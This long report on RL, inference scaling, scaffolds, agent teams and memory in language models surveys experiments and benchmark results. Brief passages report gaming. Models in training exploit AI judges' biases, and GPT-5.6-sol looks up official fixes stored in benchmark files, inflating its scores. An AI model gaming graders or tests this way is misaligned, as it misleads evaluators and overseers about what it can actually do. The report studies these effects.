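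Yang's test included ProRL v2, a later version of the model behind the claim that longer training adds new ability. At the token limit used in its training, ProRL v2's whole gain on physics came from finishing more of its answers. Its reach rises to 6.7 points if problems on which the starting model sometimes ran out of tokens also count as unsolved. ProRL v2 also reliably solved three problems that its starting model always missed, and the starting model reliably solved none that ProRL v2 always missed. Longer training may add a little new ability, but far less than the rise in pass@1 suggests. All 20 starting models could already reason at length, which probably left less for RL to add than in a plain base model.

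For the small open models in these experiments, most of the gain on mathematics and physics came from better use of existing ability. Such gains may still be large and continue for some time. As in the earlier 20-step example, making each step more reliable can make a long task far more likely to succeed. Reliability also matters to people who can't check the answers, because a model that is right once in 256 attempts is of no use to them.

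### Larger base models gain more

The size of the base model seems to affect how much RL can achieve. In the runs by Khatri and colleagues, Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute and had a higher ceiling. The two models also differed in design and pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Scout may have done better because a stronger base model solves more of the training problems at least occasionally, which gives RL more correct answers to reinforce. Bansal and colleagues found that models with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

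Yang found slightly more reach in larger models. On physics, reach was between 0.9 and 1.3 points for models with at least 7 billion parameters, and between −0.7 and 0.7 for smaller ones. But for the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, it fell from 1.3 points to 0.4 when an AI judge, instead of a simpler program, checked the answers.

If better pretraining also makes RL more effective, a developer that stopped improving its base models might also gain less from RL. Khatri and colleagues leave a joint scaling law for pretraining compute, model size and RL data to future work.

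### Tasks without a checkable answer

Some RL gains carry over to other subjects. All 20 models in Yang's comparison had trained on competition mathematics, and most had seen little or no physics during RL. Reliability on physics rose for all 16 models whose starting models usually finished in time, by about 3 points on average. The average gain on competition mathematics was about 8 points, though for a slightly different group of models. Microsoft AI found that adding science and mathematics problems to RL improved software engineering and tool use, while training on software engineering and tool use neither helped nor harmed science and mathematics.

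Physics answers and computer programs can still be checked, however. In Bansal's experiment, RL on mathematics neither raised nor lowered scores on the six general benchmarks. Even within mathematics, Khatri and colleagues found that small-batch runs kept improving on problems like those in training after their scores on an outside benchmark had stalled.

For advice, writing style or safety, developers need another source of scores. Microsoft AI trained a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and used other AI models as judges with written criteria. It used programs to check whatever they could, such as whether an answer kept to a word limit. The model being trained could raise its score by exploiting the judges' biases instead of giving better answers. AI judges tended to score longer answers higher, for example, so the developers penalized answers outside a normal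 range of lengths.

The reward model was also a poor guide to safety, giving at least 3 points out of 5 to 88% of the answers that broke the company's safety policy. The developers therefore gave any unsafe answer the lowest possible reward, however good it was otherwise. This kind of RL can also weaken other skills. In the last stage of training, which focused on safety and style, performance on hard reasoning problems slowly declined unless the developers kept some mathematics and programming in the training data and allowed long answers. RL can clearly change behaviour on these tasks, but a rising score is weaker evidence of ability when it comes from a judge that the model can exploit.

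### From open experiments to frontier RL

These experiments isolate the effect of RL fairly well, because they compare the same model before and after it or change one part of the method at a time. But companies train much larger models and use far more RL than any of the pass@k experiments above. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an open model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, only 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that o3's RL took about as much compute as pretraining GPT-4.

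Most of the experiments use problems with a single final answer, whereas companies also train models on long tasks in which the models run programs, read the output and try again. The output gives the model information that its base model did not have. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that RL can help create new ability when developers combine it with search, interaction or new information. Yue and colleagues also suggested that such interaction might overcome the limits they found. Results from single-answer mathematics may therefore understate what RL adds in the largest models.

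Long tasks are also harder to supply. In 2025, Redwood Research thought that a shortage of useful training tasks was limiting the growth of RL. Microsoft AI got 265,617 working tasks from 4.87 million changes to public software that were linked to a reported problem, or about 5%. A larger and more varied supply could raise the ceiling on RL gains, but the curves from Khatri's team can't show by how much, because they assume a fixed set of problems.

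## Experiments on longer reasoning, repeated sampling and search

RL can teach a model to reason at length, but developers and users can still choose how much it reasons on each question. Varying that amount changes only inference compute and leaves the parameters alone, so these experiments isolate its effect fairly well. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, distinguish three ways to spend inference compute:

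- One longer chain: the model keeps extending and revising a single line of reasoning. If it misreads the problem early on, it has to notice the mistake itself.
- Repeated sampling: the model makes many separate attempts, and a vote, a test or a scorer then picks one of the finished answers.
- Guided search: a scorer rates unfinished attempts, and the system extends the promising ones and drops the rest.

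A scorer is usually another model, trained to predict whether an answer or a step is correct. Many systems combine these methods.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once (pass@k) is 64% in 20 attempts and over 99% in 100.

Repeated sampling helps only if something can recognise the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 5% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 10%. A majority vote would then fail, and more attempts would only make the wrong result more certain. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that imperfect tests also limit the gains. If a test accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, each attempt has a 5% chance of being right and passing, and a 4.75% chance of being wrong and passing. A system that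 keeps trying until an answer passes will be right only about 51% of the time, however many attempts it is allowed.

Repeated sampling also works only if the attempts don't all share the same error. A model that misunderstands a word in the question may get every attempt wrong. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success on every problem, twenty attempts would solve 64% of the problems. If the chance is instead 10% on half the problems and zero on the rest, the average is still 5%, but twenty attempts would solve only 44%.

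### The founding results

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the average pass@k over a set of problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. If every problem had been equally hard, 20 attempts would have been enough to solve 97%, so difficulty clearly varied a lot. To reach 56% in practice, a developer would also need to already have tests that recognise a correct fix.

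Without such tests, most of the gain disappeared. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems it solved in at least one attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues chose the final answer by majority vote or with a scorer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%, because neither method could reliably find the right answers among the attempts.

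Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, also used MATH, with Google's PaLM 2-S* model and a scorer that rated each step of a solution. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty according to how often the model solved them:

- On the two easiest levels, more search eventually lowered accuracy. It found solutions that the scorer overrated, such as ones padded with repetitive steps.
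- On the next two levels, search did better than choosing among finished answers.
- On the hardest level, no method helped much.

Snell and colleagues chose the method for each problem according to its difficulty and nearly matched ordinary repeated sampling with a quarter of the compute, for example 16 attempts instead of 64. But they estimated each problem's difficulty from 2,048 attempts and left that compute out of the comparison. They also trained a version of the model to revise its answers. It turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so it still needed a vote or a scorer to choose among the original and revised answers.

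### Newer curves

Later work has concentrated on longer chains of reasoning. *s1* (2025) describes experiments that controlled how long a model reasoned. The model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition reached 57% with about 7,300 tokens of reasoning, but the gains eventually flattened or the model ran out of context window.

Agents can use far more compute, because they run commands and learn from the results. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested recent models with budgets that reached at least 100 million tokens per task. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, raising it from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by as much as 59%, and AISI saw no plateau.

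Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points in AISI's cybersecurity tests. At 3 points per doubling, for example, gaining 30 points would take about 1,000 times as many tokens. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of 180 spatial tasks, also shows diminishing returns. Claude Opus 5 solved 35.0% of the tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 50.6% at its highest, which used 3.4 times as many tokens. Each point gained took about 6,400 extra tokens per task between the low and medium settings, and about 17,200 between high and maximum.

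Newer models gain more from a large token budget. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task that models complete 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million, a larger gain than older models made. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

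### Exchanging model size for inference compute

Training and inference compute are partly interchangeable because both can raise the chance of getting a right answer. Training improves each attempt, while inference compute allows more or longer attempts. A smaller model needs less compute per token, so it can generate more tokens with the same total compute. But more attempts won't help if its chance of success on each one is zero.

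Snell and colleagues compared PaLM 2-S* with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and the same amount of training text. Making a model *M* times larger multiplies the compute for both training and use by *M*. By the usual rules of thumb for training and inference compute, a smaller model can match that total by multiplying its inference compute by:

M + 3 × (M − 1) × (training tokens / tokens generated in use)

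When *M* is 14, the small model can use about 258 times as much compute on each question if it generates 0.16 tokens in use for every token it was trained on, but only about 16 times as much if it generates 22. With the larger amount of compute, the small model generally did better than the large one on easy and medium problems. The large model did better on hard problems, or when heavy use reduced the compute available to the small model for each question. The comparison gave the small model an advantage, because the large model answered only once and had no scorer.

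Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included this exchange in the Chinchilla formula by adding a term for the number of attempts *k*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here *L* is based on pass@k. With a fixed inference budget, a model a tenth of the size gets ten times as many attempts. The best choice is then a much smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues confirmed this by training such models, though all of them had fewer than a billion parameters. The formula also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer.

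Estimates of how much inference compute it takes to replace training compute are rough. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, concluded that a developer could typically cut training compute by a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared top released models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score of 70%, against 111,000 for the others. Ruiloba Portilla reports this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but the token counts give a factor of about 14. The models also differed in data and post-training, so training compute may not explain the whole gap. According to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*, inference compute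 can replace training compute only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, using search and a scorer, beat one with 405 billion on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. But the best method depended heavily on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem.

A broader test in October 2026 was less favourable. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, gave five cheap models extra inference compute and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the strongest of the five:

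| Tasks solved | Flash, once | Flash, best result with extra inference | Opus 5.5, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (60) | 46 | 52 | 57 |
| Programming (100) | 99 | 99 | 93 |
| Workflows across several apps (160) | 78 | 82 | 148 |
| Command-line tasks (30) | 3 | 3 | 13 |

Flash is the cheaper model, but its best mathematics result was less accurate than Opus's and cost more, at $0.18 per problem at peak prices compared with $0.10. Flash led in programming without any extra inference, though Opus also reached 99 once Yang and colleagues supplied a missing software library. In the app and command-line tasks, an agent's actions change its surroundings, so the system could not simply discard a bad attempt and start again.

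Choosing an answer was again a weak point. With three attempts per case, the five models produced at least one correct program in 457 of 500 programming cases. When each model judged its own attempts, it submitted a correct one in only 376 cases, often because the judging step returned no choice. Picking the program that passed the most example tests in the problem statement yielded a correct program in 453 cases.

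### When longer reasoning does not help

Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025). In one, the question mentions an apple and an orange, includes as many as five irrelevant mathematical statements, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned longest. It kept returning to the irrelevant numbers. When the distractions were pieces of code, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

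Some of the evidence that longer reasoning causes errors is weaker than it looks. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's shortest answers to each question were right 70% of the time and its longest 30%. But a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so the length may not have caused the errors. When Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget themselves, R1's accuracy did not fall with longer reasoning, though Opus 4's still did. Accuracy also stayed high with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

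Other open models from 2025 seem to have reasoned for too long on ordinary problems. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) describes a test in which six of them had to give an answer at successive points in their reasoning. Their final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak, although picking the peak after seeing the results exaggerates the loss somewhat.

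For models released in 2026, there is good evidence that extra reasoning sometimes brings little benefit, but only weak evidence that it does harm. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.7% on a test of word meanings at its lowest setting and 94.6% at its highest. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at its "high" setting but 73 at the next setting up, where it failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed. However, they ran each task only once, and when they repeated another software benchmark four times, such losses were about as common as expected by chance. Neither test included Gema and colleagues' distracting questions, so newer models may still have that weakness.

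### Comparing models fairly

An evaluator who compares models at different reasoning budgets can mistake a gain from inference compute for one from training. If an old model gets 2.5 million tokens per task and a new one gets 50 million, AISI estimates that the larger budget alone could make the new model's time horizon seven times as long. Giving every model a small budget understates progress, because the newest models run out of tokens on the longest tasks. AISI found that progress over the past year looked about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

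The better method is to test each model at several budgets, with the same tools and the same way of choosing answers, and plot a curve for each. Each curve shows the effect of inference compute, and the gap between curves at the same budget shows the effect of changes to the model. In the simulated network attack, for example, GPT-4o agents with 10 million tokens completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 agents with the same budget completed 9.8. Extra tokens cannot explain that gain, though it still combines the effects of size, data and post-training. The curves should continue until they level off, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that an apparent plateau may come from a time limit or a cap on turns.

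Using the same reasoning setting for every model does not equalise their compute. *CLASHarness* (2026) lists about 8,800 reasoning tokens per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash at "high" and about 550 for Claude Opus 5. Comparisons also depend on whether they measure tokens or dollars. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement, Claude Opus 5.5 needed 14 to 23 times as many output tokens to match GPT-6 Astra at its default setting. At the price that Yang and colleagues list for Opus, those tokens would cost roughly $0.90 to $1.50, close to Astra's $1.04. Astra therefore used far fewer tokens for the same performance but was not clearly cheaper.

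A fair total also includes the compute used to choose an answer. Yang and colleagues list seven earlier studies that used a model to judge answers, and only two of them counted the judging compute against the same budget. Evaluators also need to check how the model uses the extra compute. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol on a software benchmark whose files contained the official fixes, and found that it looked up the fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at very high effort. Removing the fixes and restricting internet access lowered its score at very high effort from 77% to 59%, so some of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning had come from looking up the fixes.

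Longer tasks need more tokens even when a model works just as efficiently. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore recommends comparing models at the same fraction of the cost of having a human do the task. Suppose an old model could complete only a one-hour task for 5% of the human cost, and a new model completes an eight-hour task for 5%. The new model costs more to run because the task is longer, rather than because it relies more on inference compute.

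## Experiments that add tools and memory

Longer reasoning helps agents most when they can check their own work, which usually requires a tool, such as a program that runs tests. Researchers can change a model's tools, as they can its reasoning time, without retraining it.

### How a model uses a tool

An agent fixing a bug runs the program's tests, reads the error messages, changes the faulty file and runs the tests again. It repeats these steps until it submits its work or runs out of tokens, time or turns.

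METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes several versions of this loop. In ReAct, the simplest, the agent takes an action, receives the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, other copies propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a simple main loop but can start extra copies of the model, called subagents, to search files or plan.

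### The 2023 baseline

Davidson and colleagues estimated the value of such additions in 2023, before most models had much training in using tools. Besides Toolformer, they looked at these three:

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 on a question-answering test | about 0.01% | about the same |
| Looking up similar text while predicting | over 43 on one next-word dataset, lower on others | under 3.3% | under 1.1× |
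| Agent that tries, remembers and revises (LATS) | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80× |

The gains are lower bounds because each improved model beat a larger one without the addition. LATS used about 80 times as much inference compute, so its gain comes partly from making many extra attempts. The first two needed almost no extra inference compute, so they are better evidence that the tools themselves help.

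Tools also help with fewer kinds of task than a larger pretraining run, which tends to improve nearly everything. A calculator, for example, improves arithmetic. A gain of 13 on one test is therefore worth much less than 13 times the training compute.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Later experiments compare whole scaffolds. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts in all. Scaffolds designed for one benchmark usually beat a general-purpose scaffold using the same model, winning 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing published research and 11 of 12 on software problems. The general-purpose scaffold was usually cheaper.

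The best scaffold also depended on the model. On web tasks, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Some apparent gains did not come from better tools. Kapoor and colleagues discarded the results of one customer-service scaffold because its sample conversations included examples from the benchmark.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, re-analysed these benchmarks with more models added. They estimated the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences. This share was at least 0.94 on every benchmark for particular pairs of model and scaffold, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for models regardless of scaffold. On the web benchmark with the lowest share, adding unlimited tasks would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the extra tasks would not test the models in other scaffolds.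 These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds.

The largest differences come from public leaderboards. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved from 168 to 317 problems across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 percentage points. However, the teams also differed in skill and effort. Three submissions made on different dates with the same model and the same named scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314 problems.

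How well researchers connect a scaffold to a benchmark can matter even more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A large gap between two scaffolds may therefore come from one being poorly connected to the benchmark rather than the other being better designed.

### Whether elaborate scaffolds still help

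Liu and Han ran seven recent models in three scaffolds, then repeated many of the runs unchanged to see how much scores vary by chance. Mini-SWE-agent is the plainest of the three and gives the model only a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode add special tools for files, long instructions and automatic shortening of the history. For three of the models, the table gives the number of tasks solved out of the 45 hardest in SWE-bench Verified, with a range where repeated runs differed:

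| Model | Claude Code | Mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10–11 | 13–15 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23–24 | 20–21 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36–37 | 37 | 38 |

No scaffold was consistently best. Changing the scaffold altered the outcome of about 13% of these tasks, roughly the same share as repeating a run with no changes. Opus 5.5 solved at least 22 more tasks than Qwen3.6 in every scaffold. On the easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models.

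Some pairings of scaffold and model did affect scores. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode solved about 14 points more of the hard tasks than mini-SWE-agent. With Qwen3.8-27B, it trailed by 8 to 9 points on the easier tasks, where it failed to continue responses that had reached the output limit. Costs varied more than scores. The most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times between scaffolds whose success rates were within 8 points of each other.

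Even mini-SWE-agent lets a model read files, edit them and run tests. These experiments therefore measure what further engineering adds to a command line, and provide little evidence of how the models would do without tools. METR found similar results on its time-horizon tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Triframe.

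Fixing a reported bug is a fairly standard job, often limited to a few files. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, also tested ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild a whole program from scratch while testing a working copy. Here the stronger models gained from an elaborate scaffold and the weaker ones generally did not. The researchers then added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time, using the strongest model from each of two families:

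| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, editing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Automatic shortening of the history | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All components tested | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| OpenCode instead | +8.8 | +7.3 |

The file tools and specialised subagents separately add 10.5 points for Qwen, more than the gain from using all the components at once. In one task, the plain agent tested the working copy 133 times, and its program passed 25% of the final tests. With all the components, the agent ran 43 better-chosen tests, and its program passed 68%. This suggests that a scaffold can help by directing the agent's effort, even when the command line already allows every necessary action.

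Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that a strong model can also gain a lot from the choice of scaffold on questions that require web searches and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points across three scaffolds when Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only about 6 points.

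Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, and the results did not support this. But the simplest scaffold had a different web tool from the other two, so the tool may explain part of the gap. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than usual.

### Teams of agents

A team may divide a task among several agents, or have some agents check the others' work. A fair test compares this setup with a single agent that has the same total budget.

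Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with teams that had to divide the same total reasoning budget among their members. The questions required several connected facts. With 500 reasoning tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 38% of one set of questions correctly alone and 33% as a team working in sequence. The single agent did best or was statistically indistinguishable from the best team at every budget except 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning.

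There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can see, and *M* the messages that a team writes from *C*. Information theory gives:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot reveal more about the answer than the text it summarises. A single agent that used its context perfectly would therefore do at least as well as the team. Real models can overlook relevant text, so a team may do better by organising or filtering it. The inequality also does not apply if team members run searches or programs that bring in new information.

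Token budgets can be hard to equalise. On another set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66% as a sequential team and 60% alone, both with a nominal budget of 500 tokens. But Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's visible reasoning in a single call stopped well short of the budget, while a team's several calls produced more. The team may have scored higher simply because it reasoned for longer.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems (2025)* tests 260 configurations at matched compute on more kinds of task. Teams improved results by up to 9.2% on web navigation, where agents can explore separate pages in parallel. On planning tasks with steps that depend on each other, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems (2026)* describes the same pattern in earlier work and notes that a team can also divide up material too long for one agent's context window.

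A team of agents does not always outperform a single agent, even with more compute. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent (2026)*, a team with two to three times the compute of a single agent only matched the single agent's score of 0.739. In the ProgramBench experiment, subagents with general roles such as architect and tester lowered scores, even though the models wrote about 50% more tokens.

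Dividing up a checklist can still help. *The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) compared a single agent that checked credit memos against six requirements with a team of three agents that checked two requirements each. On three models, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of one class of defects. But on the two Claude models, a single agent run three times, with a defect reported if any run found one, balanced detections and false alarms better than the team did. The best current reason to use a team is that parts of the work can be done separately, since repeated attempts by one agent can often match a team's other benefits.

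### Facts stored in parameters

A model can use facts that training stored in its parameters. It can also get facts without further training from its context window, an outside store that it searches, and notes it wrote in earlier sessions.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge a model's parameters can hold. They trained small models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained and could test how much the models recalled. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

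A date of birth within a 180-year period is one of about 65,700 possibilities, which takes 16 bits to specify. At 2 bits per parameter, storing it takes about 8 parameters, so a billion-parameter model could hold at most about 125 million such dates. The real number would be lower, because a model must also store the names attached to the dates and everything it knows about language.

*How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) found a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. It used random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could use all of its capacity for memorization. Allen-Zhu and Li measured something different, the knowledge that a model could recall when asked.

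By either measure, capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Larger models should therefore keep getting better at recalling rare facts without help, as long as those facts appear often enough in the training text.

### Text in the context window

A model can use a new fact immediately if the scaffold puts it in the context window. The fact doesn't need to be repeated and no parameters change, but accuracy can fall well before the window is full.

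Many tests of long context hide one sentence in a long text and ask about it. A model can often find the sentence by matching words in the question. *NoLiMa* (2025) removes this shortcut. The text might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden, where the opera house is. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short texts but 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its advertised window. Newer models may do better, but a large window does not guarantee that a model can use everything in it.

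A scaffold can shorten the history to make room, but it risks deleting something the agent will need. On ProgramBench, Hu and colleagues replaced long outputs with short previews and summarised old messages when necessary. This cut the text the models read by 54% and 77%, but caused the losses of 4.9 and 3.9 points in the table. An agent building a whole program needs detailed requirements from much earlier in the task.

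Shortening the history helps more when the context window is small. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which better management of the history nearly doubled the score of a small model with a 20,000-token window. In their own tests, mini-SWE-agent never shortened the history and stopped if the window filled up, yet it matched Claude Code on average. Recent models' windows are apparently large enough for most bug fixes.

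### Retrieval from an outside store

Retrieval keeps most of the text outside the model. The scaffold or the model searches a database and puts only the most relevant passages in the context window. A database can hold far more facts than the parameters can, and updating it doesn't require retraining the model.

DeepMind's RETRO, from 2022, is the best-known attempt to measure how far retrieval can substitute for model size. While predicting text, it looked up similar passages in a database of 2 trillion tokens. It performed about as well as GPT-3 on a broad collection of text, despite having 25 times fewer parameters. Davidson and colleagues estimate a larger gain, above 43, for this kind of retrieval, but that estimate comes from one dataset, and they found lower gains on others. Next-word prediction is also an especially favourable test for retrieval, because a model can sometimes copy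 the next words from a nearly identical passage, so neither figure shows that a small model with a database can reason like one 25 times larger.

Retrieval also fails if the search misses the right passage. *The Harness Is the Model (2026)* tested how well four models followed a bank's conduct rules. On average, the models handled 87.3% of cases correctly when they could reach the rules only by searching, and 90.5% in a fixed pipeline. One model scored 82.1% with search and 93.6% when a second step reviewed its work. The overall difference between search and the pipeline is small, but there is no sign that searching helped the models follow the rules better.

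### Notes and long-running agents

An agent can also write notes, such as a plan, a record of failed attempts or a user's preferences, and read them in a later session. Notes preserve conclusions that would otherwise be lost with the context window, but they can also preserve mistakes.

Little evidence so far shows that keeping notes brings large gains. In the banking test, a scaffold with long-term memory scored 88.5% and a plain tool loop scored 88.8%, although the cases may have needed little memory. On ProgramBench, a running list of tasks brought only small gains. In one of METR's tests, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan and found at the fourth step that its solution was poor. It submitted the solution anyway instead of revising the plan.

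*Vending-Bench* (2025) tested agents on much longer runs, in which they managed a simulated vending-machine business. They ordered stock and set prices over more than 20 million tokens, with tools for storing and searching notes. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule and never recovered. These failures did not tend to start when the context window filled up, so lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

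Those models were from early 2025, and newer agents can use long runs more productively. In AISI's simulated network attack, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. But that test measured progress on one continuous task, so it does not show whether an agent can learn from its notes over weeks of separate jobs.

### What outside memory cannot supply

Tools can replace some of a model's skills. A calculator, for example, can do the multiplication as long as the model gives it the right numbers. Examples in the context window can also bring out a skill. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a few solved examples gave GPT-3 a gain above 26 on one set of language tests and smaller gains on others.

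Other skills are harder to write down. An agent can follow a written instruction to investigate the most likely cause of an error first, but it still has to judge which cause that is. It also has to recognise when a passage is relevant and when a tool's output is wrong. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents on two science benchmarks had at least one failed tool call in almost every completed run, even when they solved the task. Agents that recovered from such errors, or from missing an instruction, were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, though stronger agents may be better at both recovering and solving tasks.

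Training also affects how well a model uses a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite work in which models fine-tuned on examples from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while base models' scores varied far less across scaffolds. The fine-tuned models still had tools in the new scaffold, but part of their skill was specific to the old one.

Notes and retrieved text can give a model the steps to take, but the model may need training before it can combine those steps reliably, as in Qu's digit-string experiment.

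### Why tools have no fixed bonus

Size and tools can increase each other's benefits, as in the invented two-by-two example, but they can also substitute for each other. On SWE-bench Verified, the elaborate scaffold OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points to 2.7 as Qwen models improved. Stronger models apparently needed less help with a familiar kind of task. Hu and colleagues suggest that training aimed at such tasks may partly explain this.

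On ProgramBench, by contrast, the extra tools and subagents helped only the strongest models, because the weaker ones could not use them well. Among DeepSeek models on SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode helped the mid-range models most and made little difference to the weakest and strongest. A model may need some ability before it can use a tool, and later become good enough to manage without it.

The trend can also depend on how researchers measure the gain. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size (2026)* tested five scaffolds on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters and found no clear change in the gap between the best and worst scaffolds as the models grew. The gap can appear to widen if the comparison includes a scaffold that fails at every size, because only the better scaffolds improve with the model. It can appear to shrink if the comparison uses strong scaffolds that are catching up.

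Progress may also occur at a different pace without tools. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, was the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. It gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. The lack of tools is only a possible explanation, because developers may have concentrated their RL on other settings. Epoch AI also had just a year of results from before reasoning models arrived, which makes a change in pace hard to detect.

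*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats all post-training improvements together as roughly tripling effective training compute each year. Applying that single multiplier to scaffolds would wrongly predict continuing gains on bug fixes, where strong models now do about as well with a plain command line as with a more elaborate scaffold. It would also miss the gains on larger projects, which appear only once a model is strong enough to use the tools.

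## Comparisons across released models

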